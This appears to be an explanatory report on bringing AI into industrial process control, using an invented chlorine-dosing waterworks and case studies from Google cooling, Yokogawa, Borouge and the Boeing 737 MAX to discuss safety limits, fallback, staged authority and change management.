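harm per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

| Demands | Failures on demand | Harm gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 1 in 100 | Once in 1,000 years |
| Once a year | 1 in 100 | Once in 100 years |

If connecting an AI raises the demands on the protective device from one every ten years to one a year, the danger grows tenfold even though the device is as reliable as before. Over a decade, the chance of at least one failure on demand rises from about 1% to about 10%. Managers may not notice, because the device will probably work every time for many years.

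An AI can increase the demands on safety systems without making any mistakes. Suppose a disturbance briefly lowers the chlorine concentration by 0.4 mg/L. At the usual setpoint of 1.0 mg/L, the water still contains 0.6 mg/L and the outlet stays open. If the AI has lowered the setpoint to 0.8 mg/L to save chlorine, the water contains only 0.4 mg/L and the outlet has to close. Optimisation often moves a process closer to its limits because operating there produces savings. The reduced maintenance that Lee and White warn about can have the same effect less directly. In their example, a nuclear plant's turbine trips more often, which causes more reactor shutdowns and puts extra demands on the reactor's safety systems.

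Demands also cause harm when the protection works, because closing the outlet interrupts the town's water supply. Demands are too rare to show a trend quickly, so the owner should also count near misses, such as readings below 0.6 mg/L, before and after connecting the AI.

The multiplication becomes less accurate when demands are frequent compared with tests. If a safety function faces more than one demand a year, IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, instead rates it by how often it fails dangerously.

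#### What an owner may claim for ordinary controls

The range check and the conventional controller also prevent harm, but an owner can't claim any reliability it likes for them. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 sets limits for ordinary control systems, meaning those that engineers haven't built to its requirements for safety systems:

- The owner may not assume that the control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years.
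- A safeguard inside the control system may count as reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most.
- If a failure of the control system starts the problem, only one safeguard inside the control system may count, and it must be separate from the part that failed.

A waterworks may not have to follow this standard, but its limits are a sensible guide. Suppose the AI in the setpoint variant sends a dangerous setpoint once a year. The range check can be counted as stopping nine in ten, which leaves one demand on the outlet device every ten years. If that device fails once in 100 demands, harm occurs once in 1,000 years. Without the range check, it would occur once in 100 years.

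The tenfold limit caps the credit an owner may claim for the range check. A working check will reject 0.3 mg/L every time, but the limit allows for faults that engineers haven't found, which may make the check accept that value every time. The credit also depends on keeping the check separate from the AI. If both run on the same computer, one crash could disable them together, and the owner shouldn't count the check at all.

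### When nobody knows how often the AI will fail

The figure of one dangerous setpoint a year was an assumption, and the owner has no good way to measure the actual rate. Lee and White wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the probability that an AI component within a system will fail. They also judged that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance about most AI systems, because the systems are too complex to test adequately.

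Simple statistics show part of the difficulty. If an AI runs for some years without a dangerous error, a rule of thumb gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible errors per year = 3 ÷ years without an error

To show that dangerous errors happen less than once in ten years, the owner would need 30 years of faultless operation. Ten identical plants could collect that in three years, but only if they faced the same conditions as the owner's plant and nobody updated the model, because the count would restart from zero with each new version.

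Designers therefore try to make the plant's safety depend as little as possible on the missing number. Lee and White suggest using conventional systems to limit the AI's inputs and outputs, so that people can trust the whole system without trusting the AI. In the setpoint variant, the owner needs evidence about the range check, the analysers and the controller, which engineers know how to assess.

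The pump variant has no such limits, so the owner has to assume a high error rate and build protection that can handle it. If the AI makes one dangerous error a year and the owner wants harm no more than once in 1,000 years, the protection can fail no more than once in every 1,000 demands. That is ten times more reliable than the device above and would typically need duplicated sensors and valves. Even then, the result depends on a guess about the AI's error rate, which is another reason to restore the conventional controller and its limits.

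If no independent system can contain the failure, Lee and White ask whether its consequences are tolerable. Consequences that could include deaths across a whole town are not, so the AI should not have that authority.

### Falling back to conventional or manual control

With all of these defences, someone or something else eventually has to run the plant, so the fallback must work at short notice. Lee and White advise designers to plan how the AI or a person will recognise that a handover is needed, how the handover will happen, and when the AI may resume control.

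#### A smooth handover

Conventional controllers often add up the difference between the reading and the setpoint over time to correct persistent errors. If the standby controller keeps adding up this difference while the AI runs the pump, it may dose far too much chlorine when it takes over. To prevent this, engineers make it track the pump's actual speed while on standby, so that the speed doesn't jump at the handover.

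This works well for a planned handover, but it can prolong an error in an emergency. If the AI has just cut the dose to 0.3 mg/L, a controller that starts there and adds 0.1 mg/L a minute needs two minutes to reach 0.5 mg/L. Another 33 cubic metres of underdosed water enters the tank in that time. An emergency handover should start from a dose that engineers know is safe, such as 1 mg/L of chlorine at normal flow.

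If a faulty chlorine analyser caused the AI to fail, the fallback can't rely on that analyser. The pump can instead dose in proportion to the flow while staff test samples by hand. If the flow meter has also failed, the safest choice may be to close the outlet.

A robot may need its AI back within a second, so it makes sense to return control automatically. Chlorine dosing is slow enough for a person to decide whether to return control to the AI. If the AI has lost control twice in a day, engineers should find out why before anyone turns it on again.

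#### Whether people can still run the plant by hand

Manual operation is the last fallback, and many organisations don't know whether they could sustain it. In its annual survey of industrial security, the cybersecurity training organisation SANS (2026) asked 696 practitioners whether their critical operations could run by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports that 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% didn't know.

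Senior security executives were more confident. In a separate SANS survey, every executive who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's business computers, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The two surveys asked different questions, and SANS didn't say how many executives responded. Their confidence doesn't seem to come from practice. Executives said that only 58% of their exercises required plant managers and frontline staff to attend, while 83% required business IT security staff (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

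The 15% needs careful interpretation. Hinton describes the respondents as industrial security professionals, and some of those who answered "don't know" may work far from the control room. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The question was also about losing the whole central control system, which is much worse than losing an AI. A plant that switches off only its AI still has its conventional controllers, if it kept them when it installed the AI.

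In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented plan, which they had practised, for running their control systems in a reduced or manual mode during an attack. This older result looks more encouraging, but the two figures don't show a decline because the 2023 question didn't ask how long organisations could keep going, and a team that completes a two-hour exercise may still lack the people to run that way for two days.

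If staff at the waterworks test the chlorine by hand every 15 minutes, they need 192 tests over two days, and someone also has to adjust the pump and watch the flow. One operator per shift might manage this for an evening but probably not for a weekend. Losing one experienced person could make it harder still. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

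A reasonable programme would switch the AI off for one shift a month and run the pump by hand for a few hours each quarter, with different staff each time. At least once, the plant should run the pump by hand for 48 hours, with the conventional controller ready to take over if the readings go wrong. Staff should also practise returning control to the AI, including first checking that its data is current and its limits are on.

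## Moving from advice to closed-loop control

Even if an AI's limits, protection and fallback work in tests, the owner doesn't know how it will behave when it runs the real process. The usual way to find out is to raise its authority in stages. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, recommends that companies first let the AI only give advice and check its reliability against what actually happened. It recommends widening the AI's authority only when there is a tested way to return to manual control. Engineers can also add two earlier stages in which the AI can't affect the process at all.

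### Five stages and the evidence for each

These criteria are suggestions for a plant like the invented waterworks. They draw on ISACA's advice and on the deployments described below.

| Stage | Evidence needed to go on | Who decides | What sends the AI back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | The AI copes with past and simulated faults, and its predictions change correctly when engineers change one setting | The engineers responsible for the process | Engineers can't explain its choices, or the benefit is unclear |
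| Running alongside the plant without effect | Its setpoints stay within the limits on live data, and engineers can explain every large difference from the plant's own | The same engineers, with experienced operators | Missing or old data, or differences nobody can explain |
| Advice | Test samples show that the suggestions were right, and operators catch planted errors | The plant manager, with operations, control engineering and security staff | A harmful suggestion, or operators who have stopped checking |
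| Supervisory control within narrow limits | The AI sends no harmful setpoints and few that the limits reject, handovers to the conventional controller work, and the benefit is measurable | The senior person who owns the risk | A broken limit, an unexplained handover or a failed safeguard |
| Wider control | The same evidence again before each widening, plus tested independent protection before any direct control | The same person, in writing | Any of the above, or conditions that the earlier stages didn't cover |

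Offline tests need a simulator as well as past records. If the AI would have chosen 0.8 mg/L when the plant was dosing 1.0, the records show only what happened at 1.0.

In the second stage, the AI receives live data but its setpoints go only to a log. This exposes problems that tidy historical data can hide, such as a sensor that reports in the wrong units. It can also reveal mistakes in the limits.

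The AI can first affect the water at the advice stage. Because of automation bias, an operator's acceptance of a suggestion isn't good evidence that it was right, so someone has to compare the suggestions with test samples.

In the fourth stage, the waterworks could let the AI choose setpoints from 0.9 to 1.1 mg/L, on day shifts only. With the earlier allowance of 0.3 mg/L for analyser error, a setpoint of 0.9 guarantees only 0.6. That is enough for flows up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and the AI should hand over to the conventional controller above that flow. The owner can then extend the setpoint range, the permitted flow or the hours. Changing one at a time makes it easier to find the cause if something goes wrong.

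ISACA wants cybersecurity, control engineering, operations and compliance staff to share these decisions, and warns about models that data scientists approve but process engineers never review. The vendor should supply evidence, but neither the vendor nor a manager whose bonus depends on the savings should decide. Whoever decides should write down the criteria before the stage begins, because people are tempted to call a trial finished when the results look good.

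### Google's cooling systems

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, describe neural networks trained on sensor records from Google's data centres to predict energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would keep the data centre within its operating limits. In a test on a live data centre, Google turned the recommendations on and off and reported 40% less cooling energy with them on. The post shows data from one typical day and doesn't give the length of the test.

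Two years later, Google let the AI act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that operators had learned useful practices from the AI's recommendations but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

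Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors and sent its chosen actions to the data centre. Google called this direct control, but a local control system first checked each instruction against its own limits. The arrangement is therefore closer to the waterworks' setpoint variant than to its pump variant. Google lists eight safeguards. For example, the AI discarded low-confidence actions, and operators could return to the conventional rules at any time. Google also gave the AI a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later.

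Google reported a 12% improvement in cooling efficiency at launch and about 30% nine months later. These 2018 figures compare efficiency with the period before AI control, while the 2016 test compared recommendations on and off, so they don't show that direct control saved less than advice had. Both sets of figures come from Google. The two posts are ten and eight years old, so they can't show how Google cools its data centres today.

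#### The trials in commercial buildings

The most informative evidence comes from a later project by Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of an AI on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its actions, which it scores with a reward, in this case for lower energy use. Every five minutes, the AI chose temperature and flow setpoints and how many pumps and cooling towers to run.

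Each trial lasted three months. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days, so that both faced similar weather and demand. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Energy use was 9% lower under the AI at one site and 13% lower at the other.

This is a much fairer comparison than one with past years. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so the savings over an average plant might have been larger. But the trials ran between the hot and cold seasons, and the AI saved less in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment had little spare capacity.

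The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions, which it could always obey, and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as water temperature. It could only predict whether conditions would stay within their limits, and it sometimes broke those limits, about as often as the conventional controller did. If it broke one by more than a set tolerance, or found no permitted action, the conventional controller took over until an operator switched the AI back on.

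Facility managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely, and some of the limits were wrong. A few contradicted each other, so that no action was allowed. Others stopped the AI from doing things the conventional controller did routinely. The researchers found some of these by comparing the two controllers' decisions. A waterworks could make the same comparison before the AI controls anything.

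*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Yokogawa's distillation column

The longest-running of these deployments is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to JSR during the first trial and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. A distillation column at the plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers had failed to keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The control company Yokogawa gave this job to a reinforcement-learning AI, which set the valve openings itself. This corresponds to the pump variant in the waterworks.

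The project went through nearly all the stages in the table. According to Yokogawa (2022), the AI learned on a simulator, and engineers then checked it on past data, including how it behaved when problems occurred, and on live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, adds that operators spent six months reviewing the AI's recommendations and entering the valve settings they accepted. If engineers found the AI's behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they sent it back for more training.

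The AI then ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. It worked within fixed limits, and the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Sakura reported no manual takeovers and no product that failed its specification.

The absence of takeovers is weaker evidence than it sounds. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't expected. The employee doesn't say how the calls ended. The AI may well have been right each time, but operators who feel they need permission to take over will do so less often than operators who can act on their own.

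After a maintenance shutdown, a more stable version of the AI began running in April 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the AI after almost a year of tests, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa also reported that the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control. In 2026 Sakura said the AI had been running for more than four years without model-related problems. The plant keeps the level within 5% of its target and hopes to reach 2%.

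All these figures come from the vendor and the operator, who both benefit from success. Still, four years of routine use is strong evidence that the AI is useful to the plant, because the operator could have gone back to manual control at any time.

### The Borouge pilot

Much less is public about the pilot at the plastics manufacturer Borouge in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* announced Borouge's plan with the control company Honeywell in June 2025. In January 2026, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* reported that the companies had completed a proof of concept in a live production environment.

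In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Honeywell employee Russ Ford describes an AI agent that identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight, which he calls a closed-loop operation (Ford, 2026). This is more ambitious than saving energy in steady conditions, because abnormal situations are rarer and more varied.

The January announcement describes up to 20% higher efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs as potential gains. None of these accounts specifies which part of the plant the agent controlled, how long it ran, how often it acted, what its limits were or how often operators had to step in. Without that information, another plant can't use the pilot as evidence for its own decision.

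In June, Honeywell (2026) launched the technology as a product called Experion Cognition, with sales due to begin in the third quarter. It said the system had predicted alarms an average of five to ten minutes ahead in several pilots. Borouge planned further demonstrations and was assessing whether to use the technology more widely, so its project was still a pilot in mid-2026. Honeywell seems more cautious about buildings. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's chief technology officer said in October that people would run the new building AI for now.

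### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose the waterworks AI gives hourly advice for 90 days and none of its 90 × 24 = 2,160 suggestions is harmful. If each suggestion has a probability p of being harmful, the probability of a clean trial is (1 − p)^2,160. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^2,160 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 2,160 = 0.14%

As in the earlier rule of thumb for years without an error, the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above 0.14%, fewer than one trial in 20 would turn out this well. But at 8,760 suggestions a year, a rate of 0.14% would still mean about 12 harmful ones.

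More frequent suggestions wouldn't lower the annual bound. One suggestion a minute would give 129,600 in 90 days and a far lower bound per suggestion, but the AI would also make 60 times as many suggestions a year, so the annual bound would still be 12. Only a longer trial or a trial at more plants can lower it.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- Every suggestion has the same chance of being harmful. In reality the risk is probably higher during start-ups and faults, and 90 days at a plant that restarts twice a year may include no start-up at all.
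- Errors are independent. A biased analyser could make every suggestion wrong for a whole day. Counting days instead gives 3 ÷ 90 = 3.3%, or about 12 bad days a year, each with up to 24 harmful suggestions.
- Staff notice every harmful suggestion. A dose that is slightly too low for the flow may pass as normal.
- The AI and the plant stay the same. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so no single version had a long record.
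- Nobody chose when to stop the trial after seeing the results.

A 90-day trial is still worth running because it is likely to expose a poor AI. If 0.2% of suggestions were dangerous, as in the earlier example with about 18 a year, we would expect about four during the trial. The chance of seeing none would be only about 1.3%.

By the same arithmetic, the true rate at Yokkaichi could still have been as high as about 31 problems a year after 35 clean days. After four clean years, the upper bound is 0.75 a year, provided that the AI and the conditions haven't changed much.

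In a trial of an agent that corrects abnormal situations, the number of situations matters more than the number of days. If a plant has one a week, a three-month trial includes 13. An agent that handled all 13 correctly could still fail in about 21% of cases. Engineers can learn more by creating many faults on a simulator than by waiting for them to occur, although the results depend on how accurately the simulator represents the plant.

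### Why good advice doesn't prove good control

During the advice stage, an operator who rejects a bad suggestion prevents the conditions it would have caused, so the AI's next reading comes from a plant that the operator has kept running properly. In a closed loop, the AI's own actions produce the conditions it has to deal with next, so a small error can lead to a larger one.

Timing can have the same effect. Suppose an AI calculates changes to the chlorine dose from an analyser at a tank's outlet, and water takes 30 minutes to pass through the tank. If the reading is below 1.0 mg/L, the AI raises the dose by the difference, and if it is above, the AI lowers the dose by the difference. This rule works well as hourly advice. When the outlet reads 0.9, the AI suggests adding 0.1. An hour later the outlet reads 1.0, and the AI suggests no change.

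Now suppose the owner lets the AI system adjust the pump itself every ten minutes. It repeats its correction twice before the first corrected water reaches the outlet, and then overcorrects in the other direction.

| Minutes after the start | Outlet reading (mg/L) | New dose (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 110 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 150 | 1.7 | 0 |

After two and a half hours, the pump stops dosing. Even if all 2,160 suggestions in a 90-day trial were correct, the same rule would be dangerous at the new speed. A control engineer would quickly spot the danger in a one-line rule but might miss it in a neural network.

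Luo and colleagues first trained their model on records from the conventional controller, which followed fixed rules and often kept the same settings. The model could therefore predict energy use from the other readings alone, and it often ignored the settings completely. Its predictions were accurate, but it was useless for choosing between settings because it predicted the same energy use for all of them.

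The researchers couldn't detect this problem from an ordinary accuracy score. They had to change one setting at a time and check whether the prediction moved as engineers expected. For example, running two chillers when one is enough should increase energy use. They corrected it partly by giving the model fewer, more relevant inputs, and partly by training it only on data from periods when the AI was in control, although the conventional controller had produced about ten times as much data.

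Engineers at the waterworks could do a similar test before the AI controls anything. If the pump runs 10% faster at a constant flow, the predicted chlorine concentration should rise by 10%. If the model predicts no change, the engineers should retrain it, even if its past suggestions look good.

Some evidence about how an AI system behaves in closed-loop control can be gathered only by letting it control the plant. The first weeks of supervisory control are therefore still an experiment, so the system's limits should be narrow enough for the plant to tolerate a wrong result.

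### The case for moving faster

Keeping an AI system in the advice stage also has drawbacks. At Yokkaichi, adjustments every 15 minutes came to about 96 a day, and an operator who has to enter that many AI suggestions is saved little work. Google's operators complained about the same problem. During a long advice stage, people can also start accepting suggestions without checking them, so the stage may offer less protection the longer it lasts.

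A closed loop can respond at any hour and move several valves at once, which should make operation steadier. Yokogawa also claims that its AI prevents human error by removing manual entries, which is plausible, but the company gives no count of errors before and after. Honeywell argues that its agents can help less experienced operators as veterans retire. That may be true on ordinary days, but those operators would be less able to take over when the AI fails.

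Energy savings are the best-supported benefit, though the figures depend heavily on what they are compared with. The 40% at Yokkaichi is relative to manual control, while Luo and colleagues' 9% and 13% are relative to a well-tuned automatic controller. In a non-vendor study, *On-policy learning-based deep reinforcement learning assessment for building control* (2022), Lee, Rahman and colleagues found average savings of about 4% to 22%, depending on the climate. They add that such methods need to account for equipment life. In *AI cooling optimization* (2026), the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what other sites can achieve.

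Ford argues that AI may soon be able to handle more responsibility than organisations are willing to give it. Ford's employer sells such systems, but the point is fair for plants where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. If a cooling AI makes an office too warm for an hour, people are uncomfortable and someone switches it off. The owner of that office could reasonably skip the advice stage and let the AI control the cooling within narrow limits from the start. Even a waterworks might do so if its limits allow the AI to choose only safe setpoints. It is harder to justify skipping the offline tests and the period when the AI's output has no effect on the plant, because these stages put nothing at risk.

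The waterworks has little reason to hurry into closed-loop control. Lowering the dose from 1.0 to 0.8 mg/L at normal flow would save 200 grams of chlorine an hour, or about 1,750 kilograms a year. At an invented price of $3 a kilogram, that is about $5,300, which might not pay for the extra analysers, valves and tests. Sakura advises using AI where conventional control still falls short, and the waterworks' conventional controller already works well.

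An owner can also use AI to find a better rule without letting it run the process. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls direct real-time control by AI "fraught with risk" and proposes that AI instead write fixed control programs, test them in a virtual environment and then deploy them. The demonstration used coloured lights in place of a conveyor, a sensor and a robot arm, so it shows little about real plants. But a fixed program would suit the waterworks, as long as engineers also test it themselves. A conventional controller could use the formula for the safe floor to raise and lower the setpoint with the flow. At normal flow the formula gives 0.8 mg/L, so the plant would save the same amount of chlorine with no AI in the loop. The lower dose would still leave less margin before the outlet valve has to close.

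## Reviewing the decision when the AI, the plant or the permissions change

The tests and trials described so far apply to one AI in one plant with one set of permissions. If any of these changes, the level of oversight may be wrong even though nothing looks different in the control room. Owners of hazardous plants already have a procedure for this, called management of change, in which staff review a modification before anyone makes it.

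### What management of change requires

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires this procedure for processes that involve large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals. DOE's *Management of Change* (2004), part of a handbook from the US Department of Energy, gives the wording. Employers need written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. The Environmental Protection Agency has a matching rule, which J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) reproduces. Before a change, staff must consider:

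- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- the operating procedures that have to change with it
- how long it will last
- who has to authorise it

Employers must also inform and train the people the change affects. According to *Managing process changes*, an article in the safety magazine ISHN, OSHA often finds failures in how companies handle changes to equipment design and operating procedures.

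These rules may cover a waterworks that stores enough chlorine gas, though they are meant to prevent gas releases, not underdosed water. Any owner can follow the same procedure voluntarily.

The rules exempt a "replacement in kind", which OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.119* (2009) defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A new dosing pump with the same capacity as the old one would normally qualify. It is harder to decide whether a new version of an AI model does, because a pump's specification covers most of what matters to the process, while a model's might require only that it predict the chlorine concentration to within 0.05 mg/L. Two models could both meet that requirement and still choose different setpoints. The owner should treat a new version as a change unless the specification also covers how the AI behaves in unusual conditions.

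A change in staffing can also be a reason to review the decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on reorganisations, staff changes and budget revisions that could affect process safety. If the waterworks no longer has an operator on site at night, its AI runs unsupervised then, even though the software has not changed.

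### Which changes to an AI need a review

Some changes to AI never reach reviewers. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), consultant Keirsten Brager gives the examples of a vendor that turns on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, and an employee who connects an approved tool to a new data source. The review procedure therefore has to name the kinds of change it covers.

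| What changes | Example in the waterworks | What staff should check again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor installs a retrained model | Its choices in recorded and simulated faults |
| Prompts and settings | A manager tells the AI to give more weight to chlorine costs | Its choices near the limits |
| Data sources | A different type of analyser replaces the old one | The analyser's valid range, and whether the protection still has its own sensor |
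| Plant equipment | A larger dosing pump can deliver 20 mg/L | The highest dose the AI can cause |
| Operating range | New housing raises the normal flow | The contact time and the lowest safe setpoint |
| Staffing | Nobody is on site at night | The time an operator needs to respond |
| Permissions | An engineer widens the setpoint range or gives the AI's login new access | The whole authority record and the level of oversight |

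A full review of every change would take too long, and staff would soon find ways around it. Most cases can be sorted quickly by asking whether the change could make an entry in the authority record wrong or a test result out of date. If it couldn't, a short note is enough.

Some models change too often for anyone to review each new version. Luo and colleagues, for example, retrained their cooling AI every day. The owner of such a system can instead review the retraining procedure once, have software test each new version, and keep the limits outside the model.

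Reviewers also have to consider changes together. Suppose one team at the waterworks wants to lower the setpoint floor from 0.8 to 0.6 mg/L, and another wants to raise the flow from 1,000 to 1,500 cubic metres an hour, which cuts the contact time from 30 minutes to 20. If the sensors are accurate, the first change alone gives a product of concentration and contact time of 0.6 × 30 = 18, and the second alone gives 0.8 × 20 = 16. Both meet the required 15, but together the changes give only 0.6 × 20 = 12. A yearly review of the whole arrangement can catch combinations like this, as well as model drift, which has no clear start date.

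### The Boeing 737 MAX

Official investigators have documented in unusual detail how the authority of one flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX grew. The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional software with no machine learning. It was involved in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed all 346 people on board.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The US accident investigator's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) explains that MCAS acted by itself during manual flight with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches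 on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

#### How the authority grew

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how the design of MCAS changed. At first MCAS could act only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, about four times as much. MCAS could activate repeatedly, so the new limit didn't cap the total movement.

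Boeing had already put a more restricted version on a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

#### What Boeing checked again

Boeing reassessed MCAS after the redesign. According to the NTSB, pilots tried the expanded function in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept unintended activation in the "major" hazard class, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing also told the House committee that it had informed regulators of the wider speed range many times, and that Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff had watched the expanded function in flight tests.

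In the simulator tests, engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have done, but didn't simulate the faulty sensor that might trigger it. A false reading would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots in the simulator had an easier problem than the crews later faced.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international team of aviation authorities, found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its safety and hazard assessments as MCAS changed, adequately reviewed its design assumptions, or identified the possible effects on the crew's workload.

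Outdated information also affected a decision about the pilots' manual. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee couldn't establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

#### One sensor and four seconds

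Two other weaknesses existed before the redesign. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether this made the system vulnerable to a single failure. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, another engineer wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty. The engineer was wrong, and participants in a meeting a week later decided that no redesign was necessary.

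Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended activation as a familiar stabiliser fault and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but could find no record of sharing them with the FAA.

#### The two crashes

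Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. In the last six minutes or so, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered most of these movements but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. That captain switched off the electric trim, which disconnected MCAS from the stabiliser, and the crew landed safely.

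On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor wrongly read about 59 degrees higher than the right. Flight data suggest that the crew used the same cut-out switches, but this didn't undo what MCAS had already done, just as disconnecting a dosing system doesn't correct underdosed water already in the tank. The stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before the impact, the switches seem to have been back in their normal position. MCAS then acted once more, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

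The regulator's later review, FAA (2022), lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. Boeing's redesign after the crashes uses both sensors.

#### What the case shows about authority

A safety judgement about a function that can move the stabiliser 0.6 degrees at high speed doesn't automatically apply once the function can move it 2.5 degrees over a wider range of speeds. Repeating the assessment may not help if reviewers keep the same assumptions about sensors and people. Complying with the rules isn't enough either. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS but no breach of its regulations.

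The increase in authority was not the only cause of the crashes. The single sensor and the four-second assumption needed attention even under the original limit of 0.6 degrees. These facts don't establish whether the crews would have recovered under that limit.

The comparison with AI is also limited. MCAS followed fixed rules, so engineers could have worked out in advance exactly how it would respond to a false reading, whereas a learned model may respond in ways its developers can't predict. Boeing's managers chose to expand MCAS at a meeting with a known date, but a vendor may change a learned model without anyone at the plant making a decision. The MAX is good evidence of how an organisation can mishandle a growth in authority, but it provides little evidence of how learned models fail.

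### When a vendor updates the model

The security standard CIP-010 requires US grid operators to control changes to the more important computer systems that run the grid. CIP-010-4, the version in force in December 2026, requires them to keep a baseline for each system, listing its operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches, and to authorise changes to that baseline.

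Ampyx Cyber pointed out in September 2026 that a vendor's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering the baseline. For example, a utility's control room might use an AI that runs on the vendor's servers and suggests how to relieve an overloaded line. If the vendor replaces the model overnight, the AI can give different advice in the morning even though the utility's own computers still have the same software, ports and patches.

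The gap is probably narrower for models installed on the utility's own computers, since a new model often comes with a new software version, which the baseline would record. Many AI tools don't run on the systems the standard covers, so their owners could comply with every rule and still miss a model change.

The next version of the standard, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, won't close the gap. It drops the itemised baseline and instead covers changes that alter the behaviour of cyber security controls, such as passwords, network access and event logs. An update that changes only the AI's advice wouldn't fit that description. *CIP-010-5* takes effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

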